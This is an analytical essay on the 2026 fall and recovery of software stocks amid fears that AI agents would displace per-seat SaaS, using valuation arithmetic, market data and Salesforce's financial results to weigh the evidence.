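Reports differ about the trigger. Traders in London, where the selling started, pointed to the release on Anthropic's website. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The tech stock free fall doesn't make any sense*, instead describes the fall as a reaction to remarks by Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. On an earnings call the previous evening, Karp had argued that AI now wrote and managed business software so well that many SaaS companies risked becoming irrelevant. Both events came before the fall, but the first shares to drop included those of RELX and Experian, which sell legal, business and credit information. The legal plugin fits those early losses better than a general remark about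 software does.

The shares probably fell because investors changed their minds about what AI laboratories would sell. A free preview that was four days old can't have taken much revenue from anyone. Start-ups such as Harvey and Legora already offered AI tools to lawyers, but Legora depends on models from companies like Anthropic. Anthropic owns its models and could adapt them to one industry after another, so it could compete with the start-ups as well as the older suppliers.

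Over the whole week, 164 companies in the three sectors lost $611 billion, despite a rebound on the Friday. Thomson Reuters' Canadian shares fell 20%, their steepest weekly fall ever. Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, reports that the S&P index lost more than 26% between late January and its April low. The loss from its October peak was more than 33%, so the index had already fallen by roughly a tenth by late January.

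### The relapse in June and the recovery

Software shares rose after companies reported their first-quarter results, then fell again. On 18 June the S&P 500's software sector reached its lowest point in more than two months, according to 每日经济新闻's *标准普尔500软件板块跌至两个多月以来的低点，最新跌幅达2.1%* (2026). By 22 June Salesforce shares were down about 43% for the year, and shares in Guidewire, which sells software to insurers, were down 45.4%. Accenture's shares had fallen nearly 20% in one day the week before, after the consultancy cut its forecast and said AI was reducing demand for traditional IT services. Accenture mostly sells its employees' work rather than subscriptions, so its problems are little evidence about demand for per-user software subscriptions.

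The lasting recovery began in late June. From July to September, the S&P index had its biggest quarterly rise since the second quarter of 2020. In late August, good results lifted Salesforce's shares by as much as 14% in after-hours trading, and shares of Snowflake, a data company, by more than 20%.

OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra. On 8 September, when the market reopened after a holiday, Salesforce and Intuit fell by about 4% and ServiceNow by about 5%. The S&P index lost only 1.4%, its second daily fall in a row. Astra was far more capable than the February plugins, but it hurt share prices much less. Investors may have already allowed for better agents, or the August results may have reassured them. By 6 October the index was at its highest level since November 2025.

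The most recent figure for the whole sector comes from 钛媒体's *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (2026), which uses an index of 153 enterprise software companies. The index is equally weighted, so a small company counts as much as Microsoft. It had fallen 23.8% by 10 April and then rose 25% from its low by 10 November. An index that started at 100 would have dropped to 76.2 and then recovered to about 95.

| Measure | Fall | Later position |
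|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 software and services index | More than 33%, from late October 2025 to April | Up 5% for the year on 6 October |
| IGV fund | About 25%, from the start of the year to 13 April | Up 5.3% for the year on 12 October |
| 153 companies, equally weighted | 23.8% by 10 April | About 5% below its starting level on 10 November |

The figures for IGV come from Ehsan (2026), in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*, except for its fall to 13 April, which is calculated from the two gains he reports. He also notes that the fund was still 0.7% lower in October than a year earlier. Performance varied widely between companies. Shares in the computer security companies CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had all at least doubled in price during 2026, so an index could rise while many of its members were still well down.

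Salesforce's shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading on 2 December because its forecast for the next quarter was weaker than analysts had expected, according to *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026). Two days later the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, lost 2.3%. The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat*, interprets this as investors leaving expensive AI-related shares in general, so the fall isn't clear evidence of a new scare about software.

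### How a share can lose a third of its value while profits hold

A share's price depends on all the cash the company will ever produce, with later cash discounted. Suppose a company will produce an amount C next year, the amount grows at a rate g every year after that, and investors discount it at a rate r. The value today is then:

C/(1 + r) + C(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + C(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

As long as r is larger than g, this endless sum equals C/(r − g), which is next year's cash flow divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. That gap is usually small, so a modest change in expected growth changes the price a lot.

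Suppose a company will produce $100 million of cash flow next year, and investors use a discount rate of 10%. They had expected its cash flow to grow by 6% a year, but now expect 4% because agents may reduce the number of seats it sells.

| | 6% growth | 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's cash flow | $100 million | $100 million |
| Discount rate minus growth rate | 4% | 6% |
| Value as a multiple of cash flow | 25 | 16.7 |
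| Value of the company | $2,500 million | $1,667 million |
| Part of the value from the first ten years | $774 million | $716 million |
| Part of the value from later years | $1,726 million | $951 million |

The company loses a third of its value even though next year's cash flow is the same and the business is still growing. About 93% of the loss comes from cash flows more than ten years away. One quarter's results therefore matter mainly when they change investors' long-term expectations. Salesforce's fall in December fits this pattern, since the quarter it had just finished was better than analysts expected.

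The formula also explains why software shares fell much further than shares in slower-growing companies might have on similar news. If investors cut a slow-growing company's expected growth from 2% to zero, its multiple falls by only 20%, from 12.5 to 10.

Real share prices moved as in the example in February. Bloomberg reported that analysts had raised their forecast for 2026 profit growth at large software and services companies from 16% to 19% in a few months. Over roughly the same period, software companies' market values fell by 33% relative to their sales, according to Morgan Stanley analysts cited by Lichtenberg. Salesforce was trading at 14 times its expected profit, against an average of 46 over the previous decade. Using profit in place of cash flow and a discount rate of 10%, a multiple of 46 implies growth of about 7.8% a year forever, and a multiple of 14 implies about 2.9%.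 No company can outgrow the world economy forever, so the older multiple either reflected some years of very fast growth or was too high.

In the recovery, IGV gained 41% from 13 April to 12 October. Ehsan argues that a gain this large in six months mostly reflects higher multiples, because software profits rarely speed up that quickly. Such a gain could vanish after one season of weak forecasts. Jose emphasises profits instead. Analysts' forecast for the sector's growth in 2026 rose from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6% in early October.

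Both explanations account for part of the gain. The higher forecast raises expected 2026 profit by only about 6%, but investors price shares on the coming year's profits, and six months of growth at about 20% a year would add another 10%. Together these explain a rise of roughly 16%. The full gain was 41%, so investors must also have paid about 20% more for each dollar of expected profit. Ehsan's explanation therefore accounts for a little over half of the gain, though this estimate is rough because the forecasts and the fund cover somewhat different companies.

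### Other reasons for the fall

In the example, raising the discount rate from 10% to 12% would also have reduced the multiple to 16.7, so the fall in prices alone doesn't show whether investors expected slower growth or applied a higher discount rate.

There is good evidence that software shares had been expensive. Goldman's basket traded at more than 100 times expected profit in late 2021 and at 21 times in February 2026. If that multiple fell by about a third after October, as the ratio to sales did, it was around 31 in October, so most of the decline came before Cowork existed. Fortune (2026) reports that Deutsche Bank analysts described the February falls as a correction of perhaps overly optimistic expectations.

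Software companies' growth was also disappointing before the plugins came out. Only 71% of the software companies in the S&P 500 that had reported results by 3 February beat analysts' revenue forecasts, compared with 85% of technology companies overall. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, complained that the industry's "stalwarts" had failed investors. The weak quarter may have made investors more likely to believe the story about agents, so the two causes are hard to separate.

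When interest rates rise, investors want a higher return from shares because they can earn more from government bonds. With growth of 6%, a rise in the discount rate from 10% to 10.5% would cut the example company's value by 11%. Rates may have contributed to the renewed fall in June. 每日经济新闻 reported that week that nine officials at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, expected to raise rates before the end of the year, and that American shares and bonds both fell.

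But rates can't explain the recovery. *Enterprise Software Stocks Rally as Tech Tape Slides* (Moadel, 2026) reports that on 23 September, yields on long-term American government bonds reached their highest level in nearly two decades, and shares in Salesforce, Atlassian and Monday.com rose by around 3%. Software shares were near their highs for the year in the autumn, when they should have suffered most if rates had been the main influence. By 2 December the yield on ten-year bonds had reached 5.08%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026), and traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise rates the following week, so the pressure from rates is still growing.

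Many investors also preferred chip makers. Between the end of 2022 and early February 2026, an index of semiconductor shares more than tripled, while IGV rose 61% and the S&P 500 rose 81%. Hedge funds had cut software from a peak of 18% of their net holdings in 2023 to a record low of less than 3%. They sold more software shares than shares of any other sector in the first weeks of 2026.

These sales weren't a separate cause of the fall. Every share sold has a buyer, and the price falls only because buyers won't pay the old price. Investors who moved from software to chips often acted on one belief, that AI would be very large and its suppliers would gain more than software companies. Still, heavy selling can push prices below what most investors think a company is worth. Dubach cites Mark Murphy of JPMorgan, who described funds selling whole baskets of software shares and automated programs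 cutting positions. Such selling lowers the share prices of strong and weak companies alike, and may explain part of the quick rebounds.

In early October, the main American semiconductor index was up 87.5% for 2026, but it was well below its peak, and software shares had recently been rising faster. Investors who sell chip makers' shares don't necessarily return to software. On 2 December, chip makers fell while investors bought shares in health care companies.

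### Can both fears be right?

Bank of America published a much-quoted objection to the sell-off on the day of the plugin fall. Vivek Arya's team argued that investors were acting on two fears: that spending on AI data centres would earn poor returns and collapse, and that companies would adopt AI so widely that existing software became obsolete. "Both outcomes cannot occur at once," they wrote. If AI can replace established software, the data centres that run it should be busy and profitable.

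Arya's team covers chip companies. In the note, it defended their shares, which had fallen along with software shares, and recommended Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, among others. People often repeat the argument to defend software companies, and Dubach uses it to call the sell-off a $2 trillion pricing error. But even if the two fears can't both come true, the one about software still could. An investor who accepts Arya's reasoning and expects strong demand for data centres has more reason to worry about software.

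Investors can also be consistent in lowering the prices of both chip makers and software companies. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI spending fails, which would halve the value of chip makers, a 40% chance that AI replaces software, which would halve the value of software companies, and a 20% chance that neither happens. The two failures never occur together, but both groups of shares should still trade 20% below their value in a world without these risks. Lichtenberg makes a similar point less formally, writing that investors were repricing risk under uncertainty.

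The two outcomes may be compatible. Arya's reasoning assumes that the money software companies lose goes to the owners of AI infrastructure, but competition could pass most of it to customers. If AI replaced a fifth of the $600 billion market that Menlo estimated for rented business applications, at a tenth of the price, software companies would lose $120 billion in annual sales and AI suppliers would gain $12 billion. Dubach reports that five large technology companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 alone. AI suppliers have other customers, many of them growing fast, but they could severely harm software companies and still fail to earn back what they spent.

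Both fears could also come true because of timing. Much of the data-centre spending goes on chips that lose their value within a few years, so the returns have to come early, but software shares can fall today because of sales that agents may take in the 2030s. If companies adopt agents slowly but thoroughly, both the investors who paid for the first data centres and the owners of software shares could lose money. Arya's team itself expected turning AI into commercial products to take several years.

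Less than three weeks later, a different group at the same bank, Bank of America's European strategists, warned clients both about AI destroying corporate profits and about cuts to AI investment (Fortune, 2026). The two warnings are consistent, because a strategist can warn of two risks without predicting both.

Arya's argument holds against an investor who is certain that both outcomes will happen at the same time. Arya is also right that the agents that compete with software become more capable as data centres succeed. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expects the main test for software shares in the second half of 2027, when additional data-centre capacity might make AI coding a bigger threat. So far, neither fear has come true on a large scale. By October, semiconductor shares had soared and software shares had recovered, which is consistent with investors believing that AI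 is useful and that software companies will sell a good deal of it.

### Lenders and private equity owners

Private equity firms buy companies partly with borrowed money, and they have bought many software companies because steady subscription income made the loans look safe. If such a company loses value, its owner bears the loss before the lenders do. Suppose a firm bought the company in the example for $2.5 billion, using $1 billion of debt and $1.5 billion of its investors' money. If the company's value then falls by a third, to $1.67 billion, the debt is still $1 billion, so the owner's stake falls by 56%, to $667 million.

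The lender hasn't lost anything yet, because the company can pay its $80 million of annual interest, at 8%, from its $100 million of cash flow. But the loan now equals 60% of the company's value instead of 40%. If lenders will still lend only 40% of that value when the loan falls due, they will offer $667 million, and the owner must find another $333 million or give up some control. Software companies could therefore run into trouble years after the share prices fell, when they need to refinance.

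Investors began to allow for this in February. Reinicke and colleagues report that in the week before 3 February, prices fell for software companies' loans of the kind that banks arrange and sell to many investors. Most direct loans from private funds don't trade, so outsiders watch the share prices of business development companies, listed funds that lend to smaller businesses. Shares in one of these, Blue Owl Capital Corporation, fell by as much as 13% on 3 February, to their lowest price since 2023. It was their ninth daily loss in a row.

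The firms that manage private equity and private loans fell as well. Ares, KKR and TPG were each down more than 10% at one point that day, and Apollo and Blackstone were down as much as 8%. Those were the day's lows, and all five firms own or lend to many businesses outside software. The falls reflected investors' worry about future losses on software loans, even though the borrowers' profits were generally still growing. Listed software shares have recovered a great deal since then, which should make refinancing easier, but the recovery will do little for a borrower whose customers are cutting seats.

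## What do software companies' own results show?

Listed software companies were still growing in 2026, but much more slowly than before. In *Sector spotlight*, Candy and Harrison (2026) examined the accounts of 172 listed software and related companies for JPMorgan's commercial bank. The median company's revenue grew 13% in the year to 30 June, down from 29% at an earlier point in their data, which go back to 2016. Its margins rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the measure of profit.

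The sample of 172 companies is too broad to be a selection of successful ones, but its median doesn't show how the weakest companies did. Half of the companies grew by less than 13%, and some of those may have shrunk. Companies that failed or that private equity firms bought may be missing from the sample. Higher margins don't rule out weak demand, because a company can raise its margin by dismissing staff while its customers are leaving.

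Candy and Harrison link the slower growth to uncertainty about AI. But investors had already cut their valuation of the median company from 12 times yearly revenue in 2021 to 5.2 times in 2022, when interest rates rose and agents could do very little. By 30 June 2026 the multiple was 3.7, lower than for any earlier year in the data, although software shares had hit their June low less than two weeks before. Application companies were valued at 3.3 times revenue, and companies that sell infrastructure, such as databases and security, at 8.2 times.

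The review concludes that software faces "evolution not extinction", with some companies winning and others losing. JPMorgan's commercial bank wrote it for founders, whom it wants as customers, and JPMorgan's research department was not involved. The growth and margin figures deserve more weight than that conclusion because they come from company filings.

### Salesforce with and without its acquisitions

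Salesforce sells seats mainly to sales and customer-service departments, where agents are spreading. On 2 December it reported revenue of $11.63 billion for the quarter to 31 October, 13% more than a year earlier. In the same quarter of 2025, it had reported $10.3 billion and growth of 9% (Salesforce, 2025). Growth sped up during the year when investors feared most for the business.

Much of the increase came from Informatica, a data management software company that Salesforce bought in November 2025. Informatica contributed $470 million to the latest quarter, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026), and $456 million to the quarter before, according to Salesforce (2026).

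| | Quarter to 31 July 2026 | Quarter to 31 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.35 billion | $11.63 billion |
| Growth over a year | 11% | 13% |
| Growth without Informatica | About 6% | 8% to 9% |

The October figure still includes two smaller purchases, Contentful and the customer-service company Fin, which Salesforce completed earlier than it had first planned. In August it expected them to add about $200 million to revenue by the end of January. If half of that arrived by October, Salesforce grew by 7% to 8% without the three acquisitions. On that estimate, growth in its older business sped up a little but was not much more than half the reported rate.

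For the quarter to January, Salesforce forecast growth of 8% to 10%. Much of this apparently abrupt slowdown arises because Informatica's revenue is now in the year-earlier figure too, so it no longer counts as growth. Analysts presumably knew this and had still hoped for $12.34 billion, about 1% more than the middle of Salesforce's range. Wheatley reports that Salesforce has also agreed to buy the marketing company Braze for around $5.6 billion and Cresta, which automates customer service, for $2.7 billion. Readers of its 2027 results will have to subtract these companies' revenue as well to see how much the existing business grew.

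Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, told analysts in December that customers' seats were "durable". The headline figures in the August release don't include a seat count or a renewal rate, so outsiders can't use them to confirm his claim or to tell whether customers bought more seats or paid more for each one.

Salesforce's revenue from professional services, mostly setting up software for customers, did fall, by 4% to $525 million in the quarter to July. Saha and Panda (2026) note in *Salesforce postQ* that stronger subscriptions offset this weakness. The decline cost Salesforce little because it spent $628 million providing those services, more than customers paid for them. But Accenture said AI was reducing demand for the same kind of work.

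### What counts as AI revenue

In August, Salesforce reported nearly $3.9 billion of annual recurring revenue (ARR) from Agentforce (its agents) and Data 360 (its program for combining customer data). That was more than three times the figure a year earlier and equal to about 9% of the company's revenue at the time. Agentforce alone had more than $1.5 billion of ARR, equal to about 3% of revenue, and had grown by over 240%.

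Quartr's *Salesforce (CRM) Q2 2027 earnings summary* (2026) attributes the growth in the combined figure to Informatica Cloud as well as to new AI products, so part of the growth came from an acquisition rather than from selling more AI. In the same quarter, Salesforce widened its definition of Agentforce ARR to include its other AI offerings, such as Slackbot (an assistant in its messaging program Slack) and Headless 360 (which lets agents use Salesforce without its screens). If the year-earlier figure used the narrower definition, some of the 240% growth came from counting more products.

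Even so, the figures allow a rough estimate of growth in the rest of Salesforce. Multiplying the July quarter by four and leaving out Informatica gives yearly revenue of about $43.6 billion, up from $40.9 billion. Agentforce's ARR rose by about $1.1 billion over the same period. If all of that was revenue, everything else grew by just under 4%. The true rate would be somewhat higher if relabelled products account for part of Agentforce's increase. Growth of 4% is far from a collapse, but a company could grow that much by raising prices without selling more seats.

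The December results are harder to interpret because Salesforce left out the separate Agentforce figure, as Jadeja (2026) points out in *Salesforce Just Stopped Reporting Agentforce Revenue. Here's What It Means for Shareholders*. Investors have to rely on two broad categories that Salesforce (2026) introduced in May, "Agentforce Apps" and "Data 360, Platform & Other". The name "Agentforce Apps" is misleading for anyone looking for AI revenue, because the category covers programs that people have used through ordinary seat licenses for years. Salesforce justified the name by saying that Agentforce is embedded in every application.

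Revenue in the second category was $3.695 billion in the October quarter, up 26% after adjusting for exchange rates. If Informatica's subscriptions all belong there, growth without them was about 10%. The remaining subscription revenue was roughly $7.4 billion, up about 9%. This is the nearest available measure of Salesforce's seat business, but it also includes Agentforce and probably Fin.

Salesforce reported that its customers' agents completed 7.2 billion "Agentic Work Units", its measure of use, in the October quarter, up from 3.2 billion in the previous one. More use doesn't necessarily bring in more revenue, because the units have no fixed price and a customer that pays a flat fee can double its use without paying more.

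AI revenue is even harder to measure when one product combines agents and seats. Bookings for Salesforce's premium editions, which include both, more than doubled between the spring and summer quarters. Suppose the customer with 400 seats at $50 a month switches to 300 premium seats at $80. Its yearly bill rises from $240,000 to $288,000. The seller could count only the extra $30 per seat as AI revenue, or $108,000 a year, or it could count the whole $288,000 contract. Both figures are much larger than the $48,000 it gained, and neither shows that it lost 100 seats.

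Adobe reports its AI revenue under two definitions, which give very different totals. In September 2025 it reported more than $5 billion in annual recurring revenue from "AI-influenced" products, which included older products with AI features, and more than $250 million from "AI-first" products, which were built around AI. By mid-2026 the AI-first figure had roughly doubled to more than $500 million, but that was still no more than about 2% of Adobe's annual revenue of over $20 billion. The AI-first figure is the better measure of whether customers will pay for new AI products.

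Many software companies have no AI revenue figure to report. In a 2025 survey by the investment firm High Alpha, which Candy and Harrison cite, 70% of software companies had launched AI features, but only 41% of those, or about 29% of all the companies, formally charged for them. More than half of those that charged used ordinary subscription tiers. Jadeja notes that ServiceNow doesn't report AI revenue separately. Microsoft sells its Copilot assistant by the seat and has more than 30 million paid seats, so AI can also add seats.

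### Profit, and a stake in Anthropic

Salesforce's gross margin fell from 78.1% to 76.7% between the July quarters of 2025 and 2026. The cost of delivering subscriptions rose 23%, about twice as fast as subscription revenue. Inference would have this effect, but so would the purchase of Informatica, because accounting rules require Salesforce to record part of the price of acquired technology as a cost over several years. Without those charges, gross margin would have fallen by about 0.9 percentage points instead of 1.4. Those 0.9 points could include both inference and Informatica's running costs. The total drop is far smaller than the 12 points in the earlier example of seats replaced by agent tasks.

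Salesforce's operating profit was $2.33 billion in both July quarters, even though revenue grew by $1.1 billion. Net income still rose from $1.89 billion to $3.53 billion, helped by a $2.6 billion gain on investments. Constellation Research's *Salesforce Q2 shines amid AI demand* (2026) says most of that gain came from Salesforce's stake in Anthropic. Without investment gains, profit before tax would have fallen by about 19%, mainly because interest costs rose from $67 million to $473 million. Salesforce thus reported a record profit largely because investors put a higher value on Anthropic, one of the companies that threaten it, and that gain does not measure demand for Salesforce's software.

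In the October quarter, Salesforce kept 22.8% of its revenue as operating profit, up from 21.3% a year before. Xinhua reports that net income fell 2.5% and free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment in equipment) fell by a third, to $1.5 billion, while earnings per share rose 13%. Earnings per share could rise even though net income fell because Salesforce had bought back so many of its own shares.

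### Why lost demand shows up late

Even honest and detailed accounts would be slow to show a loss of customers. Suppose a software company has $900 million of ARR on three-year contracts, with the same number expiring each month. From January, every customer wants 20% fewer seats but can cut them only when its contract ends. The company signs no new customers.

| | Customers that have renewed by year-end | Revenue for the year | ARR at year-end |
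|---|---|---|---|
| Year before | None | $900 million | $900 million |
| Year 1 | One third | $870 million | $840 million |
| Year 2 | Two thirds | $810 million | $780 million |
| Year 3 | All | $750 million | $720 million |
| Year 4 | All | $720 million | $720 million |

In the first quarter, revenue is less than 1% below its old level, although demand has already dropped by a fifth. If the company also signs $90 million of new subscriptions a year, its ARR rises to $930 million by the end of year 1. The company could then truthfully report growth even though every renewing customer was cutting back.

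A decline shows up earlier in backlog, which is contracted revenue that the seller hasn't yet earned. In the example without new customers, revenue falls 3% in year 1. By the end of that year, the backlog due within the next 12 months has fallen 8% and the backlog due after that has fallen 15%. The later part falls most because it depends heavily on recent renewals.

Salesforce's backlog at the end of October was $65.3 billion, up 10%, and $33.6 billion of it was due within a year, up 14%, according to Eastmoney's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026). The remaining $31.7 billion was up only about 5% from $30.1 billion a year before, after growing by more than 10% in the previous year.

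Shorter contracts would produce the same pattern even if customers cut no seats, and Battery Ventures found that many customers now sign them. Benioff, however, told analysts that Salesforce had "extended contract duration across all segments". That is hard to reconcile with the slow growth of the part due after a year, unless he meant newly signed contracts, which could still be a small share of the total. Salesforce expects growth in the part due within a year to slow to 9% by January, partly because the year-earlier figure will by then include Informatica.

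New orders look healthier. In August, Salesforce's finance chief, Robin Washington, said that net new annual order value, the yearly value of new orders minus lost ones, had its strongest growth in four years. In the example, this number would fall first. Salesforce gave no amount, but if Washington's description is right, customers were not leaving in large numbers last summer.

Potential customers can react fastest because they aren't bound by a contract. Candy and Harrison cite a 2025 Menlo survey in which 47% of companies that had identified a use for an AI product put one into service, compared with 25% for traditional software. The survey has no earlier figure for traditional software, so 25% may be normal. Still, the survey suggests that a software seller could be losing new business to AI while its existing customers renew as before.

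Net dollar retention would help to separate the two groups. It compares what last year's customers pay now with what they paid then. If they paid $100 million last year and pay $96 million now, retention is 96%, and the company needs new customers to keep its revenue from falling. A software company that wanted to show that its seats would last could publish this figure alongside the number of seats.

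### Faster growth elsewhere, and some real losses

The delay is much shorter at Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data and charges for the computing they use. If a customer moves its work elsewhere, Snowflake's revenue from that customer starts to fall within weeks. Snowflake reported product revenue of $1.49 billion in mid-2026, up 37%, which is strong evidence that demand was growing at the time. But its growth is poor evidence about companies that charge per user, because Snowflake has little to lose when customers cut seats, and agents that run many queries increase its sales.

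SAP's cloud revenue was up 22% in mid-2026. Some of that growth replaces older revenue, because many of SAP's cloud customers used to pay it for licences and maintenance. When one of these customers switches to a cloud subscription, cloud revenue rises by the full subscription price, but SAP's total revenue changes only by the difference between the new bill and the old one. AI products can replace older subscriptions in the same way.

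Like Accenture, Chegg has blamed AI for doing badly. In October 2025 the company, which sells homework help to students by subscription, said it would dismiss about 45% of its staff because of AI and reduced traffic from Google. Students could get similar answers from a free chatbot. Chegg's decline shows that AI can badly damage a subscription business, but a student can leave Chegg in a minute without losing any records, which is much easier than replacing a company's accounting system.

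Salesforce's August release does not attribute any loss to AI. It lists customer attrition and uncertainty about AI among the company's risks, but American companies routinely list almost everything that could go wrong. Salesforce also recorded $174 million of restructuring costs in the six months to July, up from $40 million, without linking them to AI.

Layoffs are an ambiguous sign. Benioff said in 2025 that agents had allowed Salesforce to cut its customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, and presented this as a success for the product. If one of Salesforce's customers did the same, it would need about 4,000 fewer seats.

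### Was the panic misguided?

In August 2026, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, Steven Tian and Stephen Henriques argued in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* that fear had led investors to sell shares in some of the companies most likely to gain from AI. Their examples are Salesforce, IBM and the travel company Booking Holdings. Their claim is narrower than the title suggests, because they accept that agents will put many technology companies under pressure and that "the list of companies that look vulnerable is a long one".

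Their case for Salesforce is based on the years of customer history it holds for a great many companies. An agent that tries to close a sale has to look up the customer, record each contact and store the contract, and it needs that history to make sense of them. The three authors think AI models are becoming interchangeable while customer records are not, so cheaper AI should make the records more valuable. They quote Wells Fargo analysts who make a similar argument.

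The argument about old sales records is convincing because moving them is expensive and risky. The authors' figures are weaker evidence. They cite the 216 trillion customer records that Salesforce had processed during the year as a sign of how much data it has. But of the 104 trillion records that Data 360 took in during the July quarter, 82 trillion came through Zero Copy. This lets the platform use data from outside sources without duplicating or moving them, according to a glossary that Webull published with the transcript of Salesforce's August call. Nearly four-fifths of those records therefore stayed in other systems. Salesforce may still be the best place to combine them, but a competitor with permission could connect to the same systems.

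The State of AI Report 2026 also cites Agentforce's growth from $100 million to $1.5 billion in annual recurring revenue within 18 months of its launch. The later figure uses the wider definition that Salesforce adopted that quarter, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

The State of AI Report 2026 is on firmer ground against a milder version of the fear. According to the report, pessimists had stopped predicting the death of software companies by August and expected them to pay more to win customers and to lose the power to set prices. Salesforce's accounts offer little support for the prediction about winning customers. Sales and marketing took 34.0% of revenue in the July quarter, up from 33.6%, and charges for past acquisitions explain most of that rise. The fall in gross margin fits the prediction about prices a little better, though higher costs could have caused it without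 any pressure on prices.

The choice of companies weakens the argument about the whole industry. Booking earns its money from travel, and IBM sells consulting and mainframes as well as software, so neither depends on renting software per user. All three companies are also very large. A small company that sells one program for one task would have been a harder test, and Sonnenfeld, Tian and Henriques don't claim that such companies are safe.

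Salesforce faces the question of how much customers will pay for the records it holds when they use them through another company's product. In December it released ChatGPTforce, a plugin that lets salespeople plan meetings and update their list of expected sales by talking to ChatGPT. It had already connected its software to Claude and Microsoft's Copilot in similar ways. Desiree Motamedi, a marketing executive at Salesforce, told reporters that the permissions and controls customers have set up still apply. A salesperson who works this way depends on Salesforce's data but has much less reason to open its software.

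## Which software is most exposed, and which is best protected?

If agents take over the work people do on a program's screens, the seller needs to give customers another reason to stay. Defenders of the industry usually mention the system of record, exclusive data, switching costs, regulation and certification, links with other systems, and liability when something fails. PitchBook lists ten protections, but several, such as a large sales force and money to buy start-ups, depend more on the seller's size than on what it sells.

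### Records and exclusive data

A system of record protects its seller because everyone else treats its data as correct. If a salesperson's notes and the customer database show different prices, the company will probably invoice the price in the database. PitchBook argues that agents, too, can do little without the customer, stock and price data in these systems.

Agents could reduce the value of a system of record without replacing it. Glean, a start-up, sells a layer that searches and acts across Salesforce, Microsoft Teams, Zendesk and other programs, so employees need to open those programs less often. Some records may never be created. In *Software is Dead*, research for the investment firm Activant, Vickery (2026) gives the example of Console, a start-up that aims to resolve 50 to 70% of IT support requests before anyone creates a ticket. If Console succeeds, ServiceNow would still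 have the official list of tickets, but the list would be much shorter.

The AI labs' own choices are some of the best evidence that records still matter. *Salesforce just put its entire CRM inside Claude* (Nuñez, 2026) quotes Salesforce executive Patrick Stokes, who recalls Anthropic saying that its staff use Salesforce "pretty much exclusively through Claude". Anthropic has some of the best coding agents in the world, yet it still rents its customer database. Vickery found leading labs and makers of AI coding tools advertising for people to use Salesforce, Slack and HubSpot. But job advertisements don't show how many seats a lab pays for, and Anthropic has commercial reasons to use Salesforce, which is an investor and a large customer. A lab's engineers may also have more valuable things to build than a sales database.

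Exclusive data is a different protection, though people often confuse the two. A customer's sales history belongs to the customer, which can usually export it. Data is exclusive to the seller only if the seller gathered it, for example by recording credit histories or by watching for attacks on thousands of networks. Such data protects the seller because a coding agent that can imitate a program's functions still can't produce ten years of credit histories.

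But a newcomer can gather its own data. PitchBook says the legal start-up Harvey learns from expert users at leading law firms. Exclusive data also didn't protect RELX and Experian in February, when their shares were among the first to fall. Investors may have feared for the tools these companies sell along with the data, or they may have sold in haste. PitchBook rates exclusive data highly, but it has a commercial interest in that view because it sells hard-to-find data about private companies.

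### The cost of leaving

According to 自由時報, Andrew Wilkinson of Tiny argues that switching costs will stop protecting software companies because agents can work directly on databases, write code and move data. This is only partly convincing, because moving data is only one part of switching. An agent can do that part by reading the old system's files, writing a program to convert them and checking that the totals agree.

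Suppose a rival offers the customer with 400 seats the same service for $180,000 a year instead of $240,000. The switching costs below are invented.

| | People do the work | Agents move the data | Agents move the data, and half the staff no longer use the screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving data and rebuilding links | $150,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Training staff | $90,000 | $90,000 | $45,000 |
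| Running both systems during tests | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | $300,000 | $180,000 | $135,000 |
| Time to recover the cost | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years 3 months |

A finance director who would reject a five-year payback might accept a two-year one. But if half the staff no longer use the screens, the customer can also halve its seats. It would then pay $120,000 a year to the old seller or $90,000 to the rival, so switching would save only $30,000 a year and take four and a half years to pay off. Customers that can save money by cutting seats have less reason to switch, but the seller still loses revenue from the seats they cut.

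PitchBook still considers it extraordinarily difficult to replace a core system, and most start-ups seem to avoid trying. Vickery classified American and European start-ups that raised more than $1 million in seed funding (usually a company's first substantial investment) in 2025. Only 27% were trying to compete directly with an established software company, although 93% threatened one in some way. The common alternative, which PitchBook calls a "sidecar", is to add an agent to the customer's existing programs, as Sierra and Decagon do. These start-ups take new spending without requiring customers to switch, so high switching costs do little to stop them.

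Vickery uses Oracle as a precedent for what happens when software becomes cheap. Oracle's core product was a relational database, which stores information in linked tables, and free alternatives appeared in 1995 and 1996. These mainly attracted smaller customers and new kinds of use. Oracle kept most of its large customers because they trusted it and moving was expensive, and it also sold them applications that ran on the database. Its revenue has reached almost $70 billion a year. The precedent is encouraging for established sellers, but leaving Oracle required a lot of skilled human work, and agents are making that work cheaper.

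Links with other systems make a program more expensive to replace. If ten programs all exchange data with one another, replacing one breaks nine links. But agents can write new links quickly, and many sellers now support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common method for connecting AI models to other programs, so developers don't have to design each connection from scratch.

Salesforce opened its data and workflows to agents in this way in March. Stokes told Nuñez that customers rushed to connect Salesforce to AI tools, most often Claude, but that ordinary employees struggled to set this up and companies worried about permissions. The links became easy to use only after Salesforce and Anthropic packaged them together. This suggests that a seller's cooperation still matters a lot, and SAP has shown that a seller can withhold it.

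### Rules and responsibility

Payroll software has to apply the right tax rules wherever its customers have employees, and hospital software has to protect patients' records. Large customers also often ask for a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's assessment of how a supplier protects data. Established sellers have already met these requirements, but a new company may wait months before a customer's security team will consider it.

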